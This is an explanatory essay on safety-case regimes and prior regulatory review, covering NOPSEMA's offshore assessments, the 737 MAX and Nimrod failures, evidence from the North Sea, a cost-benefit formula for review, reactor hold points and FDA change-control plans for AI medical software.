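Even when an operator has narrowed its claim carefully, someone else usually has to judge whether the evidence supports it. The reviewer may be a government regulator, an outside firm, or the operator's own employees acting on the regulator's behalf. For offshore oil and gas in Australian waters, it is the regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), which publishes its procedures, charges and results.

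### A drilling company applies to NOPSEMA

Suppose a company has an accepted safety case for a rig that drills new wells, and now wants to use the rig to plug old wells too. Gas may have collected under the ageing cement in the old wells, so the company also wants to install equipment to handle it. The Australian Government's *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024* (2024) require a revised safety case, because the existing one covers neither the activity nor the equipment. They also require a revision when a series of modifications would together significantly change the risk of a major accident.

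Before submitting the case, the company must agree with NOPSEMA on the scope of any validation. In a validation, a competent person with access to the data confirms specified points about the new equipment. Once the case is submitted, NOPSEMA has 30 days to respond, or 90 days if the case is for a new facility. It can accept the case, reject it, or say that it needs more time and propose a timetable. A decision made after the deadline is still valid.

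In 2025 NOPSEMA sent its first notice on time for every safety case. But a notice that it needs more time also meets the deadline, so an operator may wait much longer than 30 days for an answer. For this reason, NOPSEMA's *Safety Case Lifecycle Management* advises operators to submit well ahead of the planned change.

Assessors generally assume that the operator's information is correct, according to NOPSEMA's *Safety Case Assessment Policy* (2025). They would consider whether the drilling company had identified the ways gas could escape and chosen adequate controls, but they would not test its gas detectors, which inspectors can do later on the rig. Assessors always look closely at how the operator identified major hazards, whether it has reduced the risks to as low as reasonably practicable, and whether it consulted its workers.

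They can't examine everything in that depth, so they take samples. For a new case or a five-yearly revision, they normally study at least three topics in detail, including two specific major accidents where possible. For other revisions, they choose topics based on what has changed and usually don't reassess the rest.

NOPSEMA normally asks for more information only once about a revised case and twice about a new one. If the answers are still inadequate, it prefers to reject the case because it thinks the operator probably cannot supply what is missing. It also avoids accepting a weak case with conditions, although the law allows this. The operator can correct a rejected case, normally within 180 days. If NOPSEMA rejects the second version too, the old case stays in force and the rig can keep drilling new wells, unless NOPSEMA also withdraws its acceptance of the old case.

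NOPSEMA completed 113 safety case assessments in 2025, accepting 12 of the 14 new cases and about 81 of the 99 revisions. The about 20 cases it did not accept may include safe operations that the operator described badly. Some of the accepted cases may have been unsafe when first submitted and improved after the assessors asked questions.

### Who pays

Operators pay for most of this through an annual levy. Under the schedule in NOPSEMA's *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement* (2024), a mobile drilling rig has a complexity rating of 6, which NOPSEMA multiplies by A$52,650. The operator also pays A$169,950 for its safety management system, so a company with one rig pays:

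*6 × A$52,650 + A$169,950 = A$485,850 a year*

NOPSEMA budgeted about A$26 million for safety regulation in 2024–25 and received 114 safety cases that year, according to its *2024–25 Cost Effectiveness Report*. That is about A$228,000 per case, but the levy also covers inspections and routine investigations, so the average assessment must have cost less. The operator also bears the costs of writing the case, any validation and the delay.

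The Maritime Union of Australia has argued that NOPSEMA is not independent because the industry funds it, as Hunt reported in *Unions slam NOPSEMA safety report as unreliable*. The industry levy does give NOPSEMA a financial reason to accept safety cases, since an operator starts paying it only when its case is accepted. But the government sets the rates, and operators cannot choose a more lenient assessor, whereas AI companies have mostly chosen their own outside evaluators. Parliament could remove the incentive by charging for each submission, whatever the outcome.

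### Accepting a case and certifying a product

When NOPSEMA accepts a safety case, it is satisfied that the case suits the facility and contains what the regulations require. It does not guarantee that the facility is safe. Certification concerns the product more directly. For example, the FAA issues a type certificate when it finds that an aircraft's design meets FAA airworthiness standards.

In Australia, as in Britain, an operator's legal duties stay the same after the regulator accepts its safety case. After an explosion, the drilling company could not defend itself merely by showing that NOPSEMA had accepted its case and that the company had followed it. In the US, the legal protection a manufacturer gets from certification depends on the product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the safety of a medical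 device that has passed the most demanding federal review. Aircraft manufacturers have no such general protection, and in 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of people who died in one of its certified aircraft. The families were unlikely to have been able to recover the money from the FAA, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that people cannot sue the US government over how the agency spot-checks aircraft designs.

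Liability rules affect how much depends on the reviewer. If approval protects a company from lawsuits, the company has less reason to keep looking for faults the reviewer missed, and people harmed by those faults may go uncompensated. Even a company that remains liable may care more about a delivery date next month than a possible lawsuit years later.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing first flew the 737 in 1967 and has repeatedly enlarged and updated it since. On 8 March 2017 the FAA approved the first 737 MAX by amending the existing type certificate. The MAX was the 12th derivative of the original aircraft, according to *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

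An amendment saves work because the FAA can concentrate on what is new and let many unchanged parts meet older rules. Boeing also had a commercial reason to emphasise the MAX's similarity to earlier 737s. It wanted existing 737 pilots to move to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required that training.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, which tended to raise the nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. At first MCAS worked only at high speed, needed two kinds of signal to activate, and could move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped one of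 the two signals. A single faulty sensor could then make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

This change should have reopened the safety assessment. The US transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. The certification documents Boeing sent the FAA did not describe the change. An international panel of aviation authorities had concluded in 2019 that these documents never presented MCAS as one complete function that the FAA could evaluate.

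Boeing employees did much of the checking. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to a unit inside the company whose members acted for the agency while Boeing paid their salaries. Delegation is practical because the FAA could not easily hire enough engineers who know an aircraft as well as its designers do. But these employees could come under pressure to meet a schedule they were supposed to ignore. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, FAA managers also sometimes overruled the agency's own technical experts. Using an outside firm for review does not solve every problem either, as the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft showed.

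Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's later tests of the assumption left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. In both cases a false sensor reading activated MCAS, and the crew lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people. Indonesian investigators also found maintenance and crew errors in the Lion Air crash. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed serious failures by both Boeing and the FAA.

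When NOPSEMA reviews an extension, it concentrates on what has changed, as the FAA does. This is efficient, but the reviewer depends on the applicant to describe the change correctly and to report any further design changes during the review.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer appoints to act on the FAA's behalf. It may not delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will react. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and they face penalties for knowingly hiding this information. The Act also required the FAA to improve its process for amended certificates, so that staff consider how a change affects the whole aircraft.

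Another provision barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system, which the 737 lacks. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX by then. Congress exempted them and required other safety improvements instead.

### When review is worth its cost

Prior review pays for itself, on a simple calculation, when

*p × r × H > C + B × d*

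Here *p* is the chance that the proposed extension is unsafe, *r* is the share of unsafe extensions that review catches, and *H* is the harm avoided by catching one. *C* is the cost of the review, *B* is the benefit lost per month of delay, and *d* is the length of the delay in months.

Suppose 5 per cent of proposed extensions are unsafe and review catches 40 per cent of those. Each one caught avoids £100 million of harm, which is about what HSE's figures imply for 44 deaths. The review costs £0.5 million and delays a benefit of £0.5 million a month for three months. The expected gain is 0.05 × 0.4 × £100 million = £2 million, and the cost is £0.5 million + 3 × £0.5 million = £2 million, so the review just breaks even. If only *H* and *p* change, the net gain or loss per application is:

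| Harm avoided (H) | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 million | −£1.96 million | −£1.8 million | −£1.2 million |
| £100 million | −£1.6 million | 0 | +£6 million |
| £1 billion | +£2 million | +£18 million | +£78 million |

If an unsafe extension would do £10 million of harm, the review is worthwhile only when at least half of all applications are unsafe. If the harm would be £1 billion, the review is worthwhile when at least 1 in 200 applications is unsafe.

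*H* is an average over all possible outcomes, so using the worst case instead greatly exaggerates the value of review. If an unsafe extension has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a £1 billion accident, *H* is £100 million. High stakes can also raise the cost of delay. The 737 MAX crisis cost Boeing roughly $20 billion directly. If each month of delay had cost $100 million (an invented figure), three more months of review would have been worthwhile only if the chance of a fault that serious was above about 4 per cent.

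A faster review helps only if it remains thorough. In the original example, cutting the delay from three months to one halves the total cost, so review breaks even when 2.5 per cent of extensions are unsafe. But if the reviewers' haste also halves the share of unsafe extensions they catch, the threshold returns to 5 per cent. Nobody can measure that share directly. NOPSEMA's rejection rate is a poor substitute because it counts badly written proposals as well as unsafe ones.

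The formula also omits the deterrent effect of review. Suppose 8 per cent of extensions would be unsafe if nobody reviewed them, but companies that expect questions fix or abandon some of their plans, which lowers the share to 5 per cent. That prevents another £3 million of harm per application, more than the reviewers prevent directly, although the cost of the fixes should be subtracted from this benefit. A regulator that rarely rejects anything may therefore still be useful.

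The cost side leaves out safe extensions that reviewers wrongly refuse. If reviewers block 1 in 50 safe extensions, each worth £50 million, the average loss is £0.95 million per application, almost half the original cost of review.

Finally, the formula counts a pound of harm the same as a pound of delay. A company can often make up for lost time, but nobody can reverse a death, and a contaminated coast may take decades to recover. The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to require review even when the calculation falls somewhat short of justifying it.

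### Delay, and who can afford it

Critics of prior approval argue that it protects established companies and older technology. The Australian levy illustrates part of the problem, because an operator pays the charge for its safety management system once, however many rigs it has. A company with one rig therefore pays about 39 per cent more per rig than a company with five, which pays about A$350,000 for each. A large company can also spread the salaries of its safety specialists over many applications and survive a long wait for approval that might bankrupt a start-up.

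The economist Ariel Dora Stern found in 2017 that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk medical device to the American market waited about seven months longer for approval than later entrants. Small firms were less likely to be first. An approval system can also make an old design more attractive than a new one. Boeing could develop a 1960s aircraft further under an amended certificate, while a new aircraft would have needed a full review and new pilot training.

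The critics' strongest argument is that delay can kill people, because if a new technology is safer than what people use now, every month of review prolongs the greater danger. Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves estimated in 2017 that allowing driverless cars once they were slightly safer than human drivers would, in most of their scenarios, save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Regulators have an incentive to delay, because the public blames them for an accident they permitted but rarely notices the deaths that an earlier approval would have prevented.

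Supporters of review reply that nobody knows whether a new technology is safer until someone has examined the evidence, and that a serious accident can cause a much longer delay than review does. The FAA, for example, grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. Supporters also say that review can help a newcomer, because customers and insurers who have never heard of a company may trust a regulator's judgement of it.

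These replies do not justify every delay. Stern found that approval times depended little on the technology's novelty and fell substantially once the regulator published clear guidelines. Much of the newcomers' disadvantage may therefore come from uncertainty about what to submit, which a regulator can reduce without lowering the acceptance standard. It could also charge small operators less. Some of the delay comes from applicants. NOPSEMA twice rejected BP's plans to drill in the Great Australian Bight, and oil companies criticised it for the time it took, but Energy News Bulletin's *NOPSEMA delays overstated* pointed out that companies hold the applications for part of the process.

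A firm deadline protects applicants from a slow regulator, but it is dangerous if silence counts as approval. In 1960 an American drug company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law then let the company start selling it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the clock each time. She was still waiting for satisfactory answers in late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States.

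## Whether requiring safety cases makes operations safer

The break-even calculation for prior review depended on the share of unsafe extensions that reviewers catch and on how many dangerous plans companies fix because they expect questions. Nobody has measured either figure for a safety case regime. Some critics argue that writing a safety case can make a company more confident in an operation without making the operation safer.

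### Looking for reasons why it is safe

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best known of these critics. She advised the US presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig where a blowout killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Many people were recommending safety cases as the remedy, so she read everything she could find about them and published her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011).

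Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated it in 1960. He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers had to increase, but many students guessed that they had to rise by two and proposed sets like 8, 10, 12, which fitted both rules. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it fitted the real rule but not the guess. Only six students got the rule right at their first attempt.

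An engineer who has to show that a delivery drone is safe over a suburb is in a similar position. Leveson would give the engineer the opposite task of looking for ways the drone could hurt someone. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the harm to prevent and examines each command that a person or computer can give. For the command that opens the parachute, analysts ask what happens if it never comes, comes when it shouldn't, comes too early or late, or stops too soon. They might notice that a command given a few seconds late leaves the drone too low for the parachute to open, even though every part worked as designed.

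A company could use STPA and then write a safety case based on the results. Leveson objects to regulators who let the company choose its own argument. Leveson (2014) added, in a mailing-list discussion headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, that reviewers share the bias of the people who wrote the safety case, and that no regulator can be an expert in every type of argument a company might use. She described a European regulator who relied on companies' risk calculations because their systems had become too complex for his staff to understand. She asked him how his staff could tell whether the results were reasonable, and he had no answer.

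In a later message she argued that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias. This is largely true when checking whether somebody carried out a step, but somebody still has to judge whether the required steps suit the system, and that judgment can be biased too.

### The Nimrod that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the military inquiry concluded that fuel had probably escaped during the refuelling and touched an exposed hot duct, where the pipes could reach 400°C. The crew could not get to the fire, and the bay had no automatic extinguisher.

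The Nimrod's safety case, finished the year before, described the aircraft as safe. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and his review appeared in 2009. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes his verdict that the case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". The case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

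The case did list the hazard that destroyed XV230, a fuel leak near the hot pipes, as number H73. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the review's summary, reports that H73 was wrongly rated "Tolerable". The case also omitted the fire risk that the refuelling equipment had created. It left 40 per cent of its listed hazards "Open" and another 30 per cent "Unclassified".

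Three organisations could have caught this. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the case and presented the work to the Ministry of Defence as complete without saying how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports. The ministry's team accepted the case without checking it carefully. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The engineers and aircrew at the Nimrod's base, who knew most about its fuel leaks, had no part in writing the case, and few of them knew it existed.

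Both sides of the debate can cite this accident. Haddon-Cave thought such documents had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. But he also concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. Without a safety case, the RAF would probably have kept flying the aircraft with the same fault, as it had for years.

He proposed keeping the requirement but changing how people met it. He wanted short "risk cases" that would start from the dangers instead of assuming safety, written in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The British military did keep the requirement, and *MASSC*, the UK government's manual on safety cases for aircraft, has a chapter on their pitfalls.

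Railway inspectors had complained of similar faults a few years earlier, at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, in which 31 people died. One called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". A former inspector said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the case was adequate. The Nimrod safety case was therefore not the only one with such faults, but these examples don't show how common the faults are.

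### The North Sea before and after 1993

Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, writes that major accidents used to recur in the North Sea and have ceased since the safety case regime began. In British waters, this is roughly true of disasters on the installations themselves. The collapse of the drilling rig Sea Gem in 1965, which killed 13, and Piper Alpha were the only two such accidents to kill ten or more people before the regime, and there have been none since.

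However, two accidents are too few to establish a trend. The period before the regime lasted about 28 years from the start of British offshore drilling, and the period since has lasted about 33. If the danger had been the same throughout, the chance that two randomly timed accidents would both fall in the earlier period is:

*(28 ÷ 61)² ≈ 21 per cent*

Piper Alpha is also the reason the regime exists. When a government introduces a rule because of a disaster, the period before the rule always contains a disaster, so the next few decades will probably look safer even if the rule has no effect.

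Counting only disasters can also miss narrow escapes. In March 2012 a well on the Elgin platform, off Scotland, began leaking gas, and the operator, Total, evacuated all 238 people. A flare was still burning on the platform when they left, but the gas did not ignite.

Leaks of oil and gas are a better measure because they are far more common than disasters and can lead to one. But the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) began its detailed database of leaks only in October 1992, seven months before the regulations took effect, so it has no comparable record of the earlier period. The count also varies a good deal even under the same regime, from 61 major and significant leaks in 2008/09 to 85 the year after.

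Even a clear improvement in offshore safety would be hard to attribute to safety cases. After Piper Alpha, the government also required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines and moved offshore inspection to HSE from the energy department, which promoted oil production. Equipment improved, and everyone in the industry remembered the disaster.

Britain's railways provide a rough test of removing the requirement. In 2006 the government replaced railway safety cases with safety certificates, largely to comply with European law. No passenger died in a train accident between February 2007 and August 2020. But operators still had to describe their safety management systems to get a certificate, and a few years before the change the railway had installed equipment that automatically brakes trains at risk of passing a red signal.

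### Comparing Britain and Norway with America

The commission that Leveson advised reported that offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones from 2004 to 2009. Many of the same companies operated in both. The United States relied mainly on prescriptive rules, while Britain required safety cases and Norway set goals that each company had to show it met.

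This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most offshore deaths happen one at a time, in falls, lifting accidents and transport. Wilkinson, who defends safety cases, warns in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that personal injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of a major explosion. The commission also noticed that American companies reported the lowest injury rate among comparable countries but the highest death rate, and suspected that they left many injuries unreported.

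The countries also differed in how closely they inspected. By Leveson's figures, Norway had about 100 audit and compliance staff, all with at least a master's degree or equivalent training, for 105 installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. Part of the gap in staffing is because many American platforms were small and simple. Even so, the difference in inspection could explain much of any real difference in safety, and a government could hire more inspectors without requiring safety cases.

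Leveson thinks the United States should not require safety cases, because it would never hire enough qualified people to review them and oversight would dwindle to almost nothing. She also thinks fixed rules need fewer staff.

Leveson's comparisons have similar weaknesses. She points out that civil aviation has an excellent record under prescriptive rules, and that SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, does not use safety cases. The navy started SUBSAFE after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, killing 129 people, and it has never lost a submarine certified under the programme. Wilkinson replies that one organisation runs the navy's fleet, which has only a few classes of submarine, while many different companies run offshore installations that are often unique. He also objects to Leveson's statement that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases have had "much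 higher accident rates". She gave no source, and drilling for oil might be more dangerous than flying an airliner under any rules.

### What researchers have tested

In 2003 the consultancy Vectra reviewed the literature on the British offshore regime for HSE. It found good support for the claim that safety cases had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. Views on whether safety culture had improved were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review covered benefits as people in the industry perceived them, which may differ from the actual change in risk.

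A later study for NASA, by David Rinehart and colleagues (2017), also relied on published work and interviews. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) found little systematic evidence behind the literature they covered in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, and judged the evidence for the value of safety cases weak. All three work on safety cases at the University of York, where Goal Structuring Notation began, so they had little professional reason to reach that conclusion.

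A direct trial would take far too long. Suppose researchers persuaded the operators of 20 oil platforms to write safety cases and the operators of 20 similar platforms to follow fixed rules, and that each platform has a major accident once in 1,000 years on average. The researchers would wait an average of 25 years for the first accident on any of the 40, and would need many more accidents before they could compare the groups. Habli and colleagues add that few companies would pay to assure the same system twice by different methods, or let outsiders publish the results.

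Researchers at NASA have tested the narrower question of whether engineers can calculate how confident a regulator should be in a safety case. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined proposals for doing this and found that the proposers had usually offered only an example that gave a plausible answer. According to Rushby (2017), one of the creators of Assurance 2.0, the NASA pair altered the proposers' own examples for 12 proposals and got implausible results from all of them.

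Rushby thinks these methods treat a safety case as a collection of evidence and ignore its logic. Suppose, for example, that a method scores the evidence on each of ten hazards and takes the average. If the evidence is perfect for nine hazards and missing for the tenth, the case scores 90 per cent, although nobody has shown that the tenth hazard won't kill everyone on board. Graydon and Holloway's result is a good reason to distrust a single confidence score, but it does not show whether the arguments make anyone safer.

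### After Deepwater Horizon and Richmond

American policymakers had only this evidence when they chose how to regulate offshore drilling. In 2011 the presidential commission recommended an approach similar to the North Sea's. The government tightened its rules on wells and required companies to have safety management systems, with audits, but it did not require them to get a safety case accepted.

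A second dispute began on 6 August 2012, when a corroded pipe broke at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Nineteen employees escaped the resulting cloud of flammable vapour, and about 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment in the following weeks. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, found that Chevron employees had recommended better piping. ISHN's *ALARP is needed* describes how the board compared the existing rules with a safety case regime. Under a safety case regime, Chevron would have had to show that it had reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which would have been hard to do without fixing the known corrosion problem.

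The board's chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, complained that American companies had a "default right to operate" until something went wrong (EHS Today, *CSB Proposes Major Changes to California's Process Safety Management Regulations*). In December 2013 the board's draft report urged California to adopt a safety case regime (CSB, *In Wake of Chevron 2012 Pipe Rupture and Fire in Bay Area*, 2013). In January 2014 two of the board's three members voted to postpone a decision. The final report repeated the recommendation in November 2014, with unanimous support (Oil & Gas Journal, *CSB releases final report on Chevron Richmond refinery fire*, 2014).

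Leveson suspected that some American companies favoured safety cases because they hoped to escape detailed standards and write whatever they liked. In her experience, these companies were mostly in industries with a poor safety culture. Wilkinson answered that the British regime was neither cheap nor easy for companies, and that it came from Cullen's inquiry rather than from industry lobbying. Both may be right, since a British company had to satisfy a well-staffed regulator and an American company might not have to.

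California improved its refinery rules without making companies wait for a regulator to accept a safety case. The new regulation, which took effect on 1 October 2017, requires companies to study how their equipment might corrode or crack and to consider the safest options first. The CSB seems satisfied with much of this. Its *California Refinery Safety* calls the state's actions a model for the country, and Messer (2026), in *Board Action Report*, records that in March 2026 the board closed its recommendation on safety indicators as acceptably met, one of nine it had made to the state's governor and legislature.

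Nobody can yet say whether California's refineries are safer than they would have been with safety cases. Engineers already understood the type of corrosion that broke the Richmond pipe, and a specific rule can deal with a well-understood hazard. Deepwater Horizon is a better argument for safety cases, because it was drilling in about 1,500 metres of water and American rules had not kept up with the industry's move into deep water. Just before the blowout, the crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed. No federal rule required the test or specified how to interpret it.

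A safety case might have made the company explain how the crew would know that the well was sealed. But Australia already required offshore safety cases when a well at Montara, off its coast, blew out in August 2009 and leaked for about ten weeks. A different regulator, which approved well plans, had accepted the plan for the Montara well.

### The defenders' replies

Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a serious problem and says this is why British and Australian offshore regulators challenge each case so rigorously. This reply is stronger for oil platforms than it was for the Nimrod, because the Ministry of Defence both owned the aircraft and approved its safety case. A written argument at least gives outsiders something specific to dispute, but whether they do so depends on their time, skill and independence. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software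 Systems?*, a 2018 study, lists this dependence on the regulator's culture among the main published criticisms.

Defenders also say that a safety case keeps responsibility with the operator, because a company that must explain its own dangers cannot wait for an inspector to find them. Vectra's findings give this some support. But legal responsibility does little if the operator pays someone else to analyse the dangers, as the Ministry of Defence did. The argument holds only where the people who run the operation help to write the case.

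The third reply matters most for extensions because a new kind of operation may lack the historical precedent on which Leveson prefers to base rules. Wilkinson argues that rule-makers could never have kept up with changes in offshore technology. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher then at the University of York, argued in the mailing-list discussion that even a company that follows rules has to decide whether they suit its system, and that prescriptive regulation gives it nowhere to explain that decision.

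Rae therefore saw no reason why a properly made safety case should be worse than prescriptive rules. But he doubted that any industry, except possibly rail, always made safety cases properly. He compared them to a car that is very safe below 40 miles per hour but that everyone drives at 50, and said that at some point the owner has to stop calling such a car safe.

The evidence indicates that writing a safety case sometimes leads a company to find and fix a serious hazard, but that a carelessly written one can reassure people about a dangerous machine. Nobody has shown whether safety case regimes prevent more or fewer major accidents than good rules with equally good inspection.

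### Evidence about extensions

None of the measurements separates extensions from first approvals. The North Sea figures combine new, old and modified platforms. The Nimrod's safety case was its first, although the aircraft's dangers came largely from extensions. The RAF had added mid-air refuelling during the Falklands War in 1982 and later made it permanent. By the 2000s it was also flying the ageing fleet harder, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and repeatedly postponing its retirement. If someone had written a separate case for the refuelling equipment, they would have had to ask where spilled fuel might go, but they might not have answered correctly.

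Indirect evidence suggests that a safety case may bring more benefit when operations are extended. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, which presents Leveson's views, says that major accidents often follow changes, and lists missing or ignored procedures for managing changes among the signs of a poor safety culture. The platform operator that spent £6 million on its pressure-relief piping found the problem when it had to explain an extension it had already made.

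Habli and colleagues describe a Ministry of Defence diagram, the McDermid Square, in which the need for argument, evidence and independent checking grows as the problem and the solution become less familiar. They derive two untested predictions from it. A more rigorous argument should make very little difference to the safety of ordinary wheel-brake software on a piloted airliner, but it should reduce dangerous events with software that steers an unmanned aircraft around an airport by itself. If they are right, an extension that repeats familiar work needs less argument than one that involves unfamiliar work.

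Researchers could gather some evidence without waiting for accidents. NOPSEMA assessed 99 revised safety cases in 2025, and researchers could use a regulator's files to check how often operators changed a design, rather than just the wording, before acceptance. Rae suggested experiments on what kinds of error reviewers miss and whether an explicit argument helps them. For instance, researchers could plant ten faults, such as a wind limit based on tests over open ground, in a safety case for a new route. Half the reviewers would get the full argument and the other half only the test reports. The results would give a first estimate of the share of faults reviewers catch and how much the written argument helps.

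## Approval in stages, and its withdrawal

Planting faults in a safety case would test how well reviewers read it, but a regulator can test whether the operation is as safe as the company claims by permitting a small part of it, studying the results and then permitting more. Airlines normally had to fly twin-engine aircraft up to 120 minutes from an airport for a year before they could fly them up to 180 minutes away. The drone company could similarly serve one corner of the suburb before the rest. Staged approval works only if the first stage can reveal a problem and the regulator can then withdraw its permission.

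### Hold points at a reactor

A hold point is a stage that an operator may not pass without the regulator's agreement. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) sets four of them when a company restarts a refurbished reactor, one in which engineers have replaced worn parts so that it can run for several more decades. CNSC's *How regulatory hold points contribute to the safe and successful restart* lists the four steps that need approval. Each adds a danger that the earlier tests should have prepared for:

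| Step that needs approval | What the operator should have shown by then | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Loading fuel | Pumps, valves, instruments and alarms work without fuel | Nuclear material in the core |
| Leaving the "guaranteed shutdown state", in which no chain reaction can start | The shutdown systems work with fuel in place | A chain reaction |
| Exceeding 1 per cent of full power | The reaction starts, changes and stops as engineers predicted | Significant heat |
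| Exceeding 35 per cent of full power | The cooling systems behave as predicted at moderate power | Heat up to the full amount |

At every hold point, CNSC staff must also confirm that the operator's people and procedures are ready. They inspect the site and review technical documents, then recommend whether to let the operator continue. The commission has delegated the decision to its chief regulatory operations officer. Nuclear Engineering International reported that when he released the third hold point for unit 1 at Darlington in Ontario, the operator could go above 1 per cent of full power but no higher than 35 per cent.

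The early stages are useful because an accident at low power usually does less harm. A Darlington reactor produces about 2,800 megawatts of heat at full power. Just after a shutdown, radioactive decay in the fuel still produces 6 or 7 per cent of that, roughly 180 megawatts, which can melt the fuel if the cooling fails. If the reactor has never run above 1 per cent of full power with its new fuel, the decay heat just after a shutdown is below 2 megawatts.

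A hold point can also come before a step that would be expensive to undo. CNSC's construction licence for a new type of reactor at Darlington includes three hold points: before the builder installs the foundation, before it installs the reactor vessel, and before it tests the plant without fuel. A mistake in the foundation's design is much easier to correct before construction than after the building is finished.

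Operators sometimes want several hold points released together. In June 2023 Bruce Power, another Ontario operator, asked CNSC to release both the 1 per cent and the 35 per cent hold points for a refurbished reactor. A regulator that agrees before the reactor has passed 1 per cent gives up the chance to learn from the stage in between. That may be reasonable for the fifth reactor of a familiar type, but it would defeat the purpose of staged approval for the first.

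Britain's ONR has similar powers. It can require a licensee to submit the safety case for a new or modified plant, and the licensee may not start operating the plant until ONR consents. For design changes during construction, ONR can also require the licensee to get its consent before moving from one stage to the next.

### Approving future changes in advance

Hold points would be a slow way to control software that its maker wants to improve every few months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets makers of medical devices with AI ask for approval of certain future changes when they apply to sell the device. Congress gave this arrangement a legal basis in December 2022. The company submits a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024):

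- **Description of modifications.** The company lists the specific changes it plans to make.
- **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and deliver the update, and what result counts as a pass.
- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that highlights possible fractures on X-rays of adults' wrists. The software finds 94 per cent of fractures but wrongly flags 12 per cent of healthy wrists. The company plans to retrain it each year on new X-rays of adults to reduce false alarms. Its protocol requires a test on 1,000 fractures from hospitals that supplied no training images, with three radiologists agreeing on the correct answer for each X-ray. The company may release the new version only if false alarms fall and it is 95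 per cent confident that the software still finds at least 92 per cent of fractures. In its impact assessment, the company notes that a new version might do worse on older patients with thin bones, so it tests each version separately on their X-rays.

The first retrained version detects 940 of the 1,000 fractures and flags 8 per cent of healthy wrists. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 92.5 to 95.5 per cent, so the version passes. The company updates the instructions, tells hospitals what has changed, keeps a record and releases the new version without applying again. If the company had tested it on only 100 fractures and it had detected 94, the interval would have started below 90 per cent and the version would have failed.

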